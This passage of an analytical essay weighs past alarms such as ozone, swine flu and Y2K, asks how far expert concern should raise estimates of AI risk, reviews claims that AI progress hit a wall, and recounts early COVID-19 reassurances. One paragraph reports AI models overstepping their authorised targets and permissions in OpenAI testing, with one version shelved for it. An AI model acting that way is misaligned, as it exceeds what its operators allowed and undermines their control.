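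Four out of 88 is less than 5 per cent, but that doesn't mean 95 per cent of alarms are true. The researchers were asking how often governments regulate harmless things. A count of false alarms should also include the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which large studies contradicted, although no government restricted the vaccine because of it. On the most sceptical reading, every case outside the "real risk" row was a false alarm, which would make 60 of the 88, or 68 per cent. That is well short of "nearly always", even though the cases came from people looking for false alarms. But those people may have chosen famous regulations, which tend to have some evidence behind them, and passed over less plausible scares that no government took up.

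The "real risk" row is also open to dispute. The count first appeared in a 2007 journal article, and Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that it labelled highly uncertain risks as real. According to Cox, the researchers treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. For example, they took the assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. He thinks such criteria could make even a nonexistent risk count as real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false alarms.

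Hansen and Tickner also set a high bar for calling anything harmless. They cite the strictness of the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. They accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the whole list so that others could try.

Love Canal, which is on the list, is Kuran and Sunstein's main example of a cascade. Hansen and Tickner class it as a real risk, and it could be both.

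### The ozone layer and swine flu

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upwards and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut CFC production. Slides prepared for CHE (2013), an environmental health network, cite a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

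That estimate compares the actual world with a hypothetical one without the treaty, and nobody can identify a person whose cancer the treaty prevented. A successful response to a true alarm can therefore make the alarm look false. Ozone depletion is one of the 88 cases because a book published in 1994, seven years after the treaty, listed it among environmentalists' exaggerations.

The swine flu alarm began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu and one died. The strain resembled the one from 1918, which killed at least 40 million people. Experts also had reason to expect an epidemic the following winter. Earlier epidemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so another seemed due in 1977, and a major epidemic had followed every previous new strain. The scientists whom President Ford consulted voted unanimously for vaccinating the whole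 country, and about 40 million people had the injection.

The epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The syndrome was more common among vaccinated people, and the government stopped the programme.

The experts had used a base rate too. Every new strain so far had been followed by an epidemic, but there had been only a handful, and the eleven-year cycle was based on three dates. Hansen and Tickner think that even with hindsight the decision wasn't obviously wrong, given how many people might have died. They may be right, but the episode also shows that a unanimous panel of experts can back a false alarm.

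### Y2K

Vinay Prasad asks whether AI will turn out like Y2K, but people still disagree about whether Y2K was a false alarm. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so computers might mistake 2000 for 1900. The world spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion preparing, according to Slate. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, either because the repairs had worked or because there had been little to repair.

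The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem credited the repairs and judged that the $100 billion the country spent had been necessary (*Y2K Aftermath*, 2000). Stephen Horn, who led a similar inquiry in the House, argued that company boards would never have let their firms waste hundreds of millions of dollars (Computerworld, *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K*, 2000). The boards' spending is some evidence that the repairs were needed, but they may also have spent the money because other boards did, or because they feared lawsuits.

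The Australian economist John Quiggin, one of the few commentators to express doubts before 2000, thinks most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2004) compares countries that prepared with countries that didn't. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and most of Eastern Europe ignored the problem, yet neither suffered noticeably. Quiggin also notes that Gartner, a consultancy that had promoted concern about Y2K, expected 35 per cent of the failures to occur during 1999, as computers began handling dates in the following year. He argues that, since no critical system failed in 1999, governments could have waited to see what broke and then fixed it.

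The committee found the small number of reported failures abroad "somewhat surprising". It suggested that countries which started late had learned from those that started early, and that many had turned their computers' clocks back. According to Deseret News, the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, told the Senate that the press had underreported failures abroad because people were embarrassed by them. But the committee also recorded that experts had forecast failures in 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into machinery. Testing in late 1999 reduced that estimate to 0.001 per cent, which means the original forecast was at least two thousand times too high.

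Most likely, the bug was real and the predicted collapse was not. Some repairs were surely worthwhile, since a payroll program that reads 2000 as 1900 needs fixing, but Quiggin's comparison makes it hard to believe that $100 billion was the right amount to spend. Someone listing past alarms could fairly count Y2K as true or false, depending on whether they meant the bug or the collapse.

Few people tried to find out whether the Y2K alarm was justified. In a sample of 160 news stories from October 2003 that mentioned Y2K, Quiggin found that most either used it as an example of unfounded fear or discussed the boom in equipment sales. Yet neither the American nor the Australian government had compared the costs of its Y2K programme with the benefits. *Y2K*, which Quiggin wrote 25 years after January 2000, finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that there has been almost no peer-reviewed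 research on who was right.

### Railway madness and the end of the world

Some Victorian doctors suggested in medical journals that the speed and jolting of trains could injure the brain and drive passengers insane. They thought many affected people might seem well until they suddenly attacked someone in their carriage. Newspapers spread the fear, and by-laws required insane passengers to travel in a separate carriage.

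The medical alarm about trains is a better precedent for sceptics than the alarm about comics. Qualified people proposed a mechanism that sounded plausible at the time, which is a reason to give expert concern less weight. But the doctors were predicting injuries to some passengers. It is hard to find a credible Victorian who thought trains would wipe out humanity, although people sometimes say that every new technology, trains included, once seemed like the end of the world.

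A sceptic could reply that experts who misjudge small harms will misjudge enormous ones even more badly, since a catastrophe usually requires more things to go wrong. That is a fair reason to start with a lower probability for extinction than for local harm, but it doesn't justify counting the many mistaken fears about trains, radios and microwaves as failed predictions of extinction.

The alarm over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a closer match. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the collider, claiming it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists examined the idea and rejected it. AI specialists haven't given that kind of reassurance about AI, as AI Impacts' survey shows.

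All predictions of human extinction have been false so far, but if one had been true, nobody would be here to count it. That record is therefore less reassuring than a similar record for predictions of, say, bank collapses.

### How far expert concern should move the odds

A person can start from the base rate of true alarms and adjust it for whatever makes the present case unusual. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 100 past alarms were true, and that experts were widely concerned in 6 of the 10 true alarms (60 per cent) and 9 of the 90 false ones (10 per cent). Of the 15 alarms that widely concerned experts, 6 were true. An alarm with broad expert concern would therefore have a 40 per cent chance of being true, compared with 10 per cent for alarms in general.

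The result depends heavily on the ratio. If expert concern were equally common in true and false alarms, the chance would stay at 10 per cent. If it were twice as common in true alarms, the chance would rise to 18 per cent, and if it were twenty times as common, to 69 per cent. The result depends just as much on the starting estimate. With a ratio of six, someone who thinks that one alarm in a hundred is true should raise the estimate to about 6 per cent, and someone who thinks that half are true should raise it to 86 per cent.

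Nobody has measured this ratio for alarms about technology. The Fort Dix vote and railway madness suggest that it isn't enormous, while the ozone layer and the collider suggest that expert opinion is at least some evidence. Hanania points out that AI researchers also disagree widely with one another. And multiplying the odds once because AI researchers are worried and again because people who build AI are worried would count many of the same people twice.

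A "true" alarm in this example is one about a real danger, as the alarm about CFCs was. People might deal with the danger in time, so the chance that everyone dies would be lower than 40 per cent. Most of the worried researchers think disaster is less likely than not.

### Acting on a small chance

An alarm that is probably false can still deserve a response. Suppose one airline passenger in 10,000 carries a weapon, and a scanner detects every weapon but also goes off for one in 100 of the other passengers. Guards will stop about 100 unarmed people for each armed one. Almost every alarm is false, but airports keep the scanner because searching a bag takes a few minutes and a missed weapon could kill hundreds of people. When the scanner goes off, guards search the bag, which is a more accurate test, before deciding whether to arrest anyone.

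People who hear many false alarms often stop responding. In Walkerton, Ontario, tests of the drinking water had repeatedly found signs of contamination, and for years nothing terrible followed. In May 2000, after heavy rain washed manure into a well, seven people died and more than 2,000 fell ill. The operators had other failings, but experience may have taught them that a bad test result didn't matter. Before the outbreak, they were probably right each time they assumed that a bad result would do no immediate harm.

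Precautions can do harm too. The precautionary principle holds that governments should act against serious dangers without waiting for proof. Cass Sunstein, quoted in *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology*, objects that there are "risks … on all sides", so the principle, taken literally, forbids both acting and not acting. The swine flu vaccine, for example, was meant to save lives but probably killed some people. Slowing AI could likewise delay new medicines, as Andreessen says. A small chance of disaster therefore can't justify every precaution, and a government has to compare the harm each one would do with the danger it would remove.

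In 1976 one member of the government's vaccine committee proposed making the vaccine, storing it, and injecting people only if the flu returned. In hindsight, this would have been the best choice. David Sencer, the official in charge, reportedly rejected it because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. A government that wants to wait for clearer signs of danger from AI has to answer the same objection by working out how long its measures would take to put in place after those signs appeared.

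## Whether progress stopped when it was said to have hit a wall

In March 2022, November 2024 and August 2025, sceptics prominently claimed that AI had stopped improving. Anyone can check such a claim within a year or two, whereas nobody can check an extinction warning until it is too late. The claim matters because the argument for extinction risk needs machines to become far more capable than they are now, so if progress had stopped, that would be a good reason to worry less.

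### What a wall would be

A large language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. Researchers measure its error with a number called the loss, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the word that came next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the loss fell smoothly with larger models, more data and more computation. Some of these trends held over a more than ten-millionfold increase in scale.

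Some of the loss can never go away, because even a perfect model couldn't be sure what a person will write next. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call this floor the irreducible loss and everything above it the reducible loss. If C is the computation used in training, the scaling law is:

loss = floor + A × C^(−b)

Here A is a constant, and b sets how fast the reducible loss shrinks. If b is 0.05, ten times the computation multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of about 11 per cent. The next tenfold increase takes about 11 per cent off what remains. Halving the reducible loss would take about a million times the computation.

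The formula predicted returns this poor from the start, though they may look like a wall. A company that spends ten times as much should expect only a slightly better model. It would have hit a wall if the loss were falling more slowly than the formula predicts, or if it couldn't get more data, chips or electricity. It would also have hit one, in a sense that matters more to customers, if the loss kept falling but the models became no more useful. People who announce a wall don't always say which of these they mean.

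The value of b is uncertain. Kaplan and colleagues estimated 0.050 for computation, and Henighan and colleagues estimated 0.048 for language, but both fitted the whole loss without a floor because the data didn't allow a good estimate of one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found that leaving out the floor can make the exponent look less than half its true size. If b were 0.1, ten times the computation would cut the reducible loss by about 21 per cent.

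The law also does not guarantee that the trend will continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a fit to particular experiments, not a universal theorem. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that the trend was bending, but noted that it would have to flatten eventually.

### How small gains add up

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses simple mathematics to show that shrinking improvements in a model's loss can still bring large practical gains. Many jobs consist of a series of steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting t steps right in a row is pᵗ. The longest job it can finish half the time is therefore ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p) steps.

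If a model gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it has an even chance of completing about 34 steps without a mistake. At 99 per cent it is 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent it is 693. The improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent therefore lets the model do jobs ten times as long, but someone who tested it only on single steps would see a gain of 0.9 percentage points and might conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

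The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake stays the same throughout the job and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues also ran experiments without those assumptions. They gave models a list that paired five-letter words with numbers, then asked them to keep a running total as they received one word after another. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step, but when they answered without reasoning first, even the best fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer. Models also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Making them larger didn't fix this, but letting them reason before answering did.

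This argument doesn't show that more computation is always worth buying. If ten times the computation cut mistakes per step by only 11 per cent, from 1 per cent to 0.89 per cent, the model would manage about 78 steps instead of 69. The gain is large only if mistakes on the job fall much faster than the loss. They may, since the loss averages over every word, including many that don't matter. Similarly, Henighan and colleagues found that their image models kept getting better at classifying photographs even as the loss levelled off near its floor.

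So the loss is a poor guide to whether AI has stopped getting more useful, and it is better to test what models can do.

### Two measures of capability

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of dozens of tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

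METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this the model's time horizon. The first two horizons in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and the third from its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

| Measure | Model | Date | Result |
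|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |
| METR time horizon | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| METR time horizon | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| METR time horizon | Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

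A time horizon of three and a half hours doesn't mean anyone can safely leave a model alone for that long, since the model fails half the tasks of that length. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the best models all scored "at least 16 hours" for the next year, that would show METR had run out of hard enough tasks, not that the models had stopped improving.

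The index has weaknesses too. Companies can train their models for the tests, and Epoch's figures change slightly between editions. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. But if progress had hit a wall, several models in a row should have similar scores in any edition.

### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

The best-known use of the wall metaphor is Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022. He was more cautious in the text than in the title, writing that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and were "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

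Marcus had evidence for this. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere had built models larger than GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model, and found that extra size helped less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Google researchers had concluded that larger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy. When Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, it wrote that the person drank the juice and died. In a 2021 contest to play the dungeon game NetHack, a program that followed explicit symbolic rules had beaten the best neural networks by three to one.

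Marcus also objected that Kaplan and colleagues had measured how well models predict words, which isn't the same as understanding them. He thought the scaling laws might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. Both points were reasonable, and Kaplan and colleagues had accepted part of the second.

OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and progress continued, though not at a steady pace. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years or so after April 2024 as in the two years before, so progress was slower in the years just after Marcus's essay. GPT-4 also stayed at the top of the index for a record time, and a sceptic in early 2024 could have pointed to a long stretch of little apparent progress.

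Marcus has since described the essay differently. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he said it "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". He repeated this in 2026 in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, adding that scaling still hasn't led to AGI. That is a fair account of part of the essay, which argued that AI would need to combine neural networks with symbols. Progress short of AGI can't disprove the claim that scaling won't produce AGI, but it did disprove the essay's claim that scaling might already be reaching its limits.

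Marcus was right about reliability. OpenAI hasn't stopped its models from making things up, and companies still hesitate to leave AI agents unsupervised with important work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test based on a complicated board game, which suggested that AI still struggles to learn from experience. This resembles the weakness Marcus saw in NetHack four years earlier.

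### The disappointing models of November 2024

In November 2024 the doubts came from inside the industry. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns from unlabelled text. Three unnamed sources said that researchers at the leading companies had run into delays and disappointing results while trying to build a model better than GPT-4. Hu and Tong also reported that companies had used up the easily accessible data and that power shortages had held back some training.

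Sutskever had recently founded a company that was looking for an alternative to scaling up pretraining, so he had a reason to say that the old method was finished. But he had also built his reputation on that method, which makes his remark harder to dismiss.

Most of Hu and Tong's report was about the methods companies were turning to instead, so it described a change of method rather than an end to progress. OpenAI had just released an early version of o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Noam Brown, who worked on it, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker has fixed rules and clear winners, so the same ratio is unlikely to hold for office work.

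Some later coverage emphasized the bad news much more. In *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, written for Georgetown University's law school, Sparks (2024) cited insiders who said that OpenAI's next model, codenamed Orion, wasn't reliably better than GPT-4. He saw mounting evidence that the era of "explosive, exponential AI growth may be coming to an end". Platformer's headline, *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, was more definite, though the article offered several explanations. One was a shortage of good data, which companies might overcome. A more troubling one was that large language models alone could never become superintelligent.

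The broader claim that progress had hit a wall was wrong. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch dates the overall acceleration to April 2024, seven months before journalists reported a slowdown. The journalists could hardly have known, because it takes many later models to show that a trend has changed.

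Epoch's figures also suggest that Sutskever was partly right. If ordinary models improved less than half as fast as the leading ones, pretraining alone was giving weaker gains. "Plateaued" was too strong, since 6 points a year is still progress, but companies did need another source of improvement. They found it in longer reasoning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a good result.

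A larger model is expensive to train, but a model that reasons at length also uses more computation each time it answers a question. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, so progress on tests in those subjects may overstate progress in work that is harder to check.

Pretraining may not have stopped yielding gains either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets" on pretraining as well as reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence, because the company was advertising a product and didn't say how much each contributed.

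### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after more than two years of anticipation, and many users were unimpressed. Within days, the computer scientist Michael Rovatsos suggested in an article for The Conversation (2025) that the model might mark a shift away from ever more complicated systems that nobody can understand. He thought it was hard to say whether this shift would lead towards AGI.

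Cal Newport went further in The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (2025). In the subtitle, the magazine called GPT-5 "the latest product to suggest that progress on large language models has stalled". Newport wrote that the views of critics like Marcus "seem increasingly moderate", in a passage that the blog onfocus (2025) quoted before asking whether we might be closer to the end state of AI than to its beginning.

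Newport was partly reacting to exaggeration on the other side. On his website he quoted Dario Amodei, who had said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and Sam Altman, who had said that it could rival a job seeker with a PhD. GPT-5 disappointed people who had believed such statements, but it could still have been much better than GPT-4.

Many users also hadn't tried the best version. Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted by Willison (2025), explained that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got one of the best models available and sometimes one of the worst, and that the model might change mid-conversation. On one ranking, GPT-5 came first at its highest setting but below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest. A user could therefore honestly report that GPT-5 was no better even when a tester had found that it led the field.

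In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues reported that GPT-5, when it reasoned first, could carry out more than 2,100 steps of a running-total task in a single turn. The next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 432.

Meanwhile the story kept spreading, mostly through writers passing on the same few people's opinions. The Slovak site interez.sk reported in *Čaká ju koniec?* ("Is the end coming for it?") that scientists seriously feared AI had already reached its peak. It relied on Marcus's comments to *The New Yorker*, an article in *Futurism*, and Rovatsos's suggestion, which was about a possible change in how companies build AI rather than a peak.

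A *Futurism* article was also milder than its headline. In *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Landymore quoted Yoshua Bengio telling *The Guardian* there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall". But later in the article, Bengio called stalling "a minority scenario" and said progress would more likely continue.

This looks much like an informational cascade, though not a pure one, because many of the people who said AI had stalled had used GPT-5 themselves and been disappointed. Their experience was real evidence about the product, but a poor basis for predicting what would come next.

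The index slightly supports the disappointed users. Between o1 and GPT-5 the leading scores rose about 7 points in under eight months, or 11 points a year, somewhat below the trend. Over the next thirteen months they rose 17 points, or nearly 16 a year. OpenAI says Astra solved 98 per cent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch launched that tier in July 2025, though Epoch has since corrected the set and removed some problems.

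Marcus said in *The New Yorker* that he didn't hear many companies saying the 2025 models were much more useful to them than the 2024 ones, even though the newer models scored far higher on tests. This is a better point than the claim that progress had stalled. The reason may be that organisations are slow to change, that the tests are too unlike real work, or both. Higher scores on the same tests can't show which explanation is right.

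### The newest results

The claim that progress had hit a wall came back in November 2026, when Constantin (2026) wrote in *Stanford AI100 report*, an article for The Next Web, that a long-running Stanford study of AI had found that scaling was hitting limits and AI was "not yet paying its way".

A week later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, which was less than three months old, and behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. This index differs from Epoch's, so their points aren't comparable. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. The scaling law alone can't explain a saving like that, because it describes how results improve when a given method uses more computation, and companies also keep improving the method.

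METR published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the next twelve months, and thought progress might well speed up further. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the work, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

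The Stanford finding could still be right if it means each improvement costs more than the last. By mid-November Marcus was also arguing mainly about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) cited a report that one family of Claude models had cost $10 billion to develop. He conceded that "there is an argument that things are improving", but doubted they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars going into AI. Neither index refutes him, because a technology can improve quickly and still lose its investors a fortune, as many railways did.

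### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

Like sceptics, AI experts seem to have underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts and people with good forecasting records to predict particular results, and compares their answers with what happened. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it reported that recent test scores suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. It is easier to raise test scores than to produce real-world effects, so the same experts may predict jobs or economic growth more accurately.

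Enthusiasts have poor forecasting records too. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should "stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years. Marcus noted in 2022 that AI hadn't replaced a single radiologist. Altman claimed in early 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. About fourteen months later, he said he would bet that there was a new architecture still to be found that would be as big an advance as the one behind today's models. Marcus calls this a concession. Altman didn't say that existing models had stopped improving, but his later remark fits badly with his earlier confidence.

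The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* forecast rapid AI progress in unusual detail. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it judged that the progress it could measure had run at about two thirds of the forecast speed. That was still fast, and most of the scenario's dramatic events lie further ahead, but a group that expects a self-improvement loop within a few years should push its dates back after such a result.

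Despite the 2026 scores, researchers disagree about whether such a loop has begun. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that it hasn't, and reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day say AGI arrived with this model. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 when it ran inside special software, and 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up that testers use to compare companies. The puzzles' organisers also said that a perfect score wouldn't prove a model was AGI. Even the lower score rules out the idea that progress had ended with GPT-5, since no leading model had reached 1 per cent when the test came out in March 2026.

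### What capability says about danger

People who dismissed extinction warnings because they thought AI had hit a wall have lost that reason, at least for now, though they may have others. Faster progress leaves less time to bring any danger under control, but it doesn't show that AI will cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would also require a system to do things its makers didn't intend, have enough access to do enormous damage, and avoid being stopped.

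Capability scores don't measure whether a model stays within its authorised targets. OpenAI built a test for this after the Hugging Face attack, using difficult or impossible tasks. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its targets 48 per cent of the time, and that the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for overstepping its permissions.

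## Reassuring coverage of COVID-19 in early 2020

In January and February 2020, many journalists, doctors and academics told Americans to worry less about a new coronavirus in China than about the flu. The virus went on to kill more than a million Americans. Because their articles carry dates, we can compare what the writers said with what they could have known at the time.

### From late January to mid-March

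On 26 January the Harvard epidemiologist Michael Mina told the Los Angeles Times that there was no evidence yet that the virus was more virulent than the flu. *Keeping perspective on the coronavirus outbreak* (2020), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, quoted him and passed on experts' advice not to panic. On 29 January Axios (2020) told readers that if they were "freaking out about coronavirus" but hadn't had a flu shot, they had it backwards, though it also called the virus a serious threat. At about the same time, BuzzFeed News wrote that people in the United States "should be way more worried about the flu". It quoted Nancy Messonnier of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), who said the general risk to the public was low "at this time".

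The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. The next day the news site Vox tweeted, "Is this going to be a deadly pandemic? No." It deleted the tweet in late March, as TheWrap's *Vox Deletes January Tweet About Coronavirus That Really Has Not Aged Well* reported. Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease scientist, was more careful. According to Scientific American's *How Does the New Coronavirus Compare with the Flu?*, he said that flu seasons are fairly predictable but that the new virus had "a lot of unknowns".

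The reassurance continued through February. *Flu Remains the Real Danger*, in the conservative magazine City Journal, predicted that the measures that had controlled SARS, a related virus, would probably contain the new one outside China. *Why coronavirus fears are disproportionate* (2020), from the German broadcaster DW, called it highly unlikely that cases would reach the numbers seen with flu or norovirus. On 13 February, Johnson (2020) asked on the website Big Think, *Flu kills 12,000 in 4 months. Is coronavirus panic overblown?* The same day, the technology site Recode reported on Silicon Valley's precautions, in a story that Stanford Global Health (2020) summarized as the industry worrying even though local officials said the virus was contained.

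On 25 February the CDC warned Americans to expect the virus to spread in their communities. Tangle, a political newsletter, wrote that week that President Trump was telling everyone to relax while experts said a pandemic was coming. Two days after the CDC's warning, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED updated an article that still compared the virus to the flu, *The Flu Is Still a Bigger Health Threat in the U.S* (2020).

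By 3 March some writers were telling readers to worry more about the coronavirus than the seasonal flu, as Duszynski (2020) did in *More worried about the coronavirus than the seasonal flu?* But on 16 March, five days after the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, the legal scholar Richard Epstein predicted about 500 American deaths. Econlib's *The world is what it is* records that he later raised this to 5,000.

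| Date in 2020 | Reassurance | Counts reported by then |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health: don't panic | 2,798 cases, 80 deaths |
| About 30 January | BuzzFeed News: worry about the flu | Over 7,800 cases and 170 deaths; 6 US cases |
| 1 February | City Journal: SARS measures will probably work | Almost 12,000 cases, 259 deaths; 8 US cases |
| 13 February | Johnson: panic may be overblown | Over 1,300 deaths; at least 15 US cases |
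| 24 February | DW: fears are disproportionate | Over 79,000 cases, over 2,620 deaths |
| 27 February | KQED: flu is still the bigger threat | Over 80,000 cases, 2,794 deaths |

Reported cases rose more than fourfold in the five days to 1 February. Wider testing probably explains some of that rise, but the increase should still have made people wary of using case counts to date to compare the virus with the flu. In The Money Illusion's *The world is increasingly fragile* (2020), an economist joked that one in 40 million Americans had the virus and that it might kill one in 1,000 young, healthy people who caught it, so their risk of dying from it was one in 40 billion. His first figure was about right for that day, but the calculation gives a person's risk only if the virus stops spreading.

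By late February the worldwide total was barely changing because China's outbreak had slowed, and this hid the rise in deaths elsewhere. Scientific American counted two deaths outside mainland China in early February, and DW counted 33 by 24 February.

### Sunstein's two columns

On 28 February Sunstein, who had developed the theory of availability cascades with Kuran, wrote in Bloomberg Opinion that many people were "more scared than they have any reason to be". He blamed "probability neglect", the tendency to focus on how frightening an outcome is and overlook how likely it is.

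He described an experiment by Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich. People would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. They would pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. When the chance was 99 times as large, people would therefore pay 18 times as much to avoid losing the money, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock.

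The experiment shows that people can neglect a probability that a researcher gives them, but nobody could give them the probability of a pandemic. Sunstein began by admitting that no one could specify the size of the threat, and a writer for UnHerd asked how he could then know that people were exaggerating it. Sunstein also urged officials to give the public probabilities, but he didn't give one for the virus.

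Sunstein was writing about personal risk "as of now", and an average American's chance of catching the virus that week was small. But on the same day, Gil (2020) told company founders in *Coronavirus (COVID-19) PSA for Startups* about a second Californian case with no known source, and about new cases in Washington State and Oregon. Sunstein thought many people would cancel holidays without adequate reason, but someone deciding whether to cancel an April flight needed to know how far the virus would have spread by then.

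On 26 March, Sunstein (2020) supported expensive precautions in *This Time the Numbers Show We Can’t Be Too Careful*. He relied on Michael Greenstone and Vishan Nigam's estimate that moderate social distancing would prevent 1.7 million American deaths over seven months. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, which makes the benefit $17 trillion. Greenstone and Nigam adjusted for the age of the people saved and still got over $8 trillion, or about $60,000 per household. A second team, which also counted the costs of stricter measures, estimated a net benefit of about $5 trillion.

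Sunstein didn't mention his earlier column. He did change his advice when better estimates appeared, as we would expect of someone whose view rests on evidence. But those estimates came out after the virus had spread across the country, and anyone who waits for such figures in a fast-growing epidemic will act late. His expertise in cascades and biases didn't keep him from misjudging the risk in February. It may even have made his judgment worse, by giving him a ready explanation for people's fear before he had worked out whether it was justified.

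### How the reassurance spread

Some of the copying is easy to document. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) republished a KFF Health News story in which a doctor joked about renaming influenza "XZ-47 virus" so that people would fear it. Johnson quoted BuzzFeed News and Axios to support his suggestion that the panic was overblown. *Yeah, Coronavirus is bad, but the flu is worse* (2020), an article in the student newspaper LHS Statesman, repeated BuzzFeed's figures in nearly the same order. It mistakenly gave BuzzFeed's figure of more than 5,000 American flu deaths in the first two weeks of 2020 as the total for the season.

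A reader who saw all these articles might have counted six sources when there were three or four. Still, many reporters called their own experts, who may have agreed because they were looking at the same figures.

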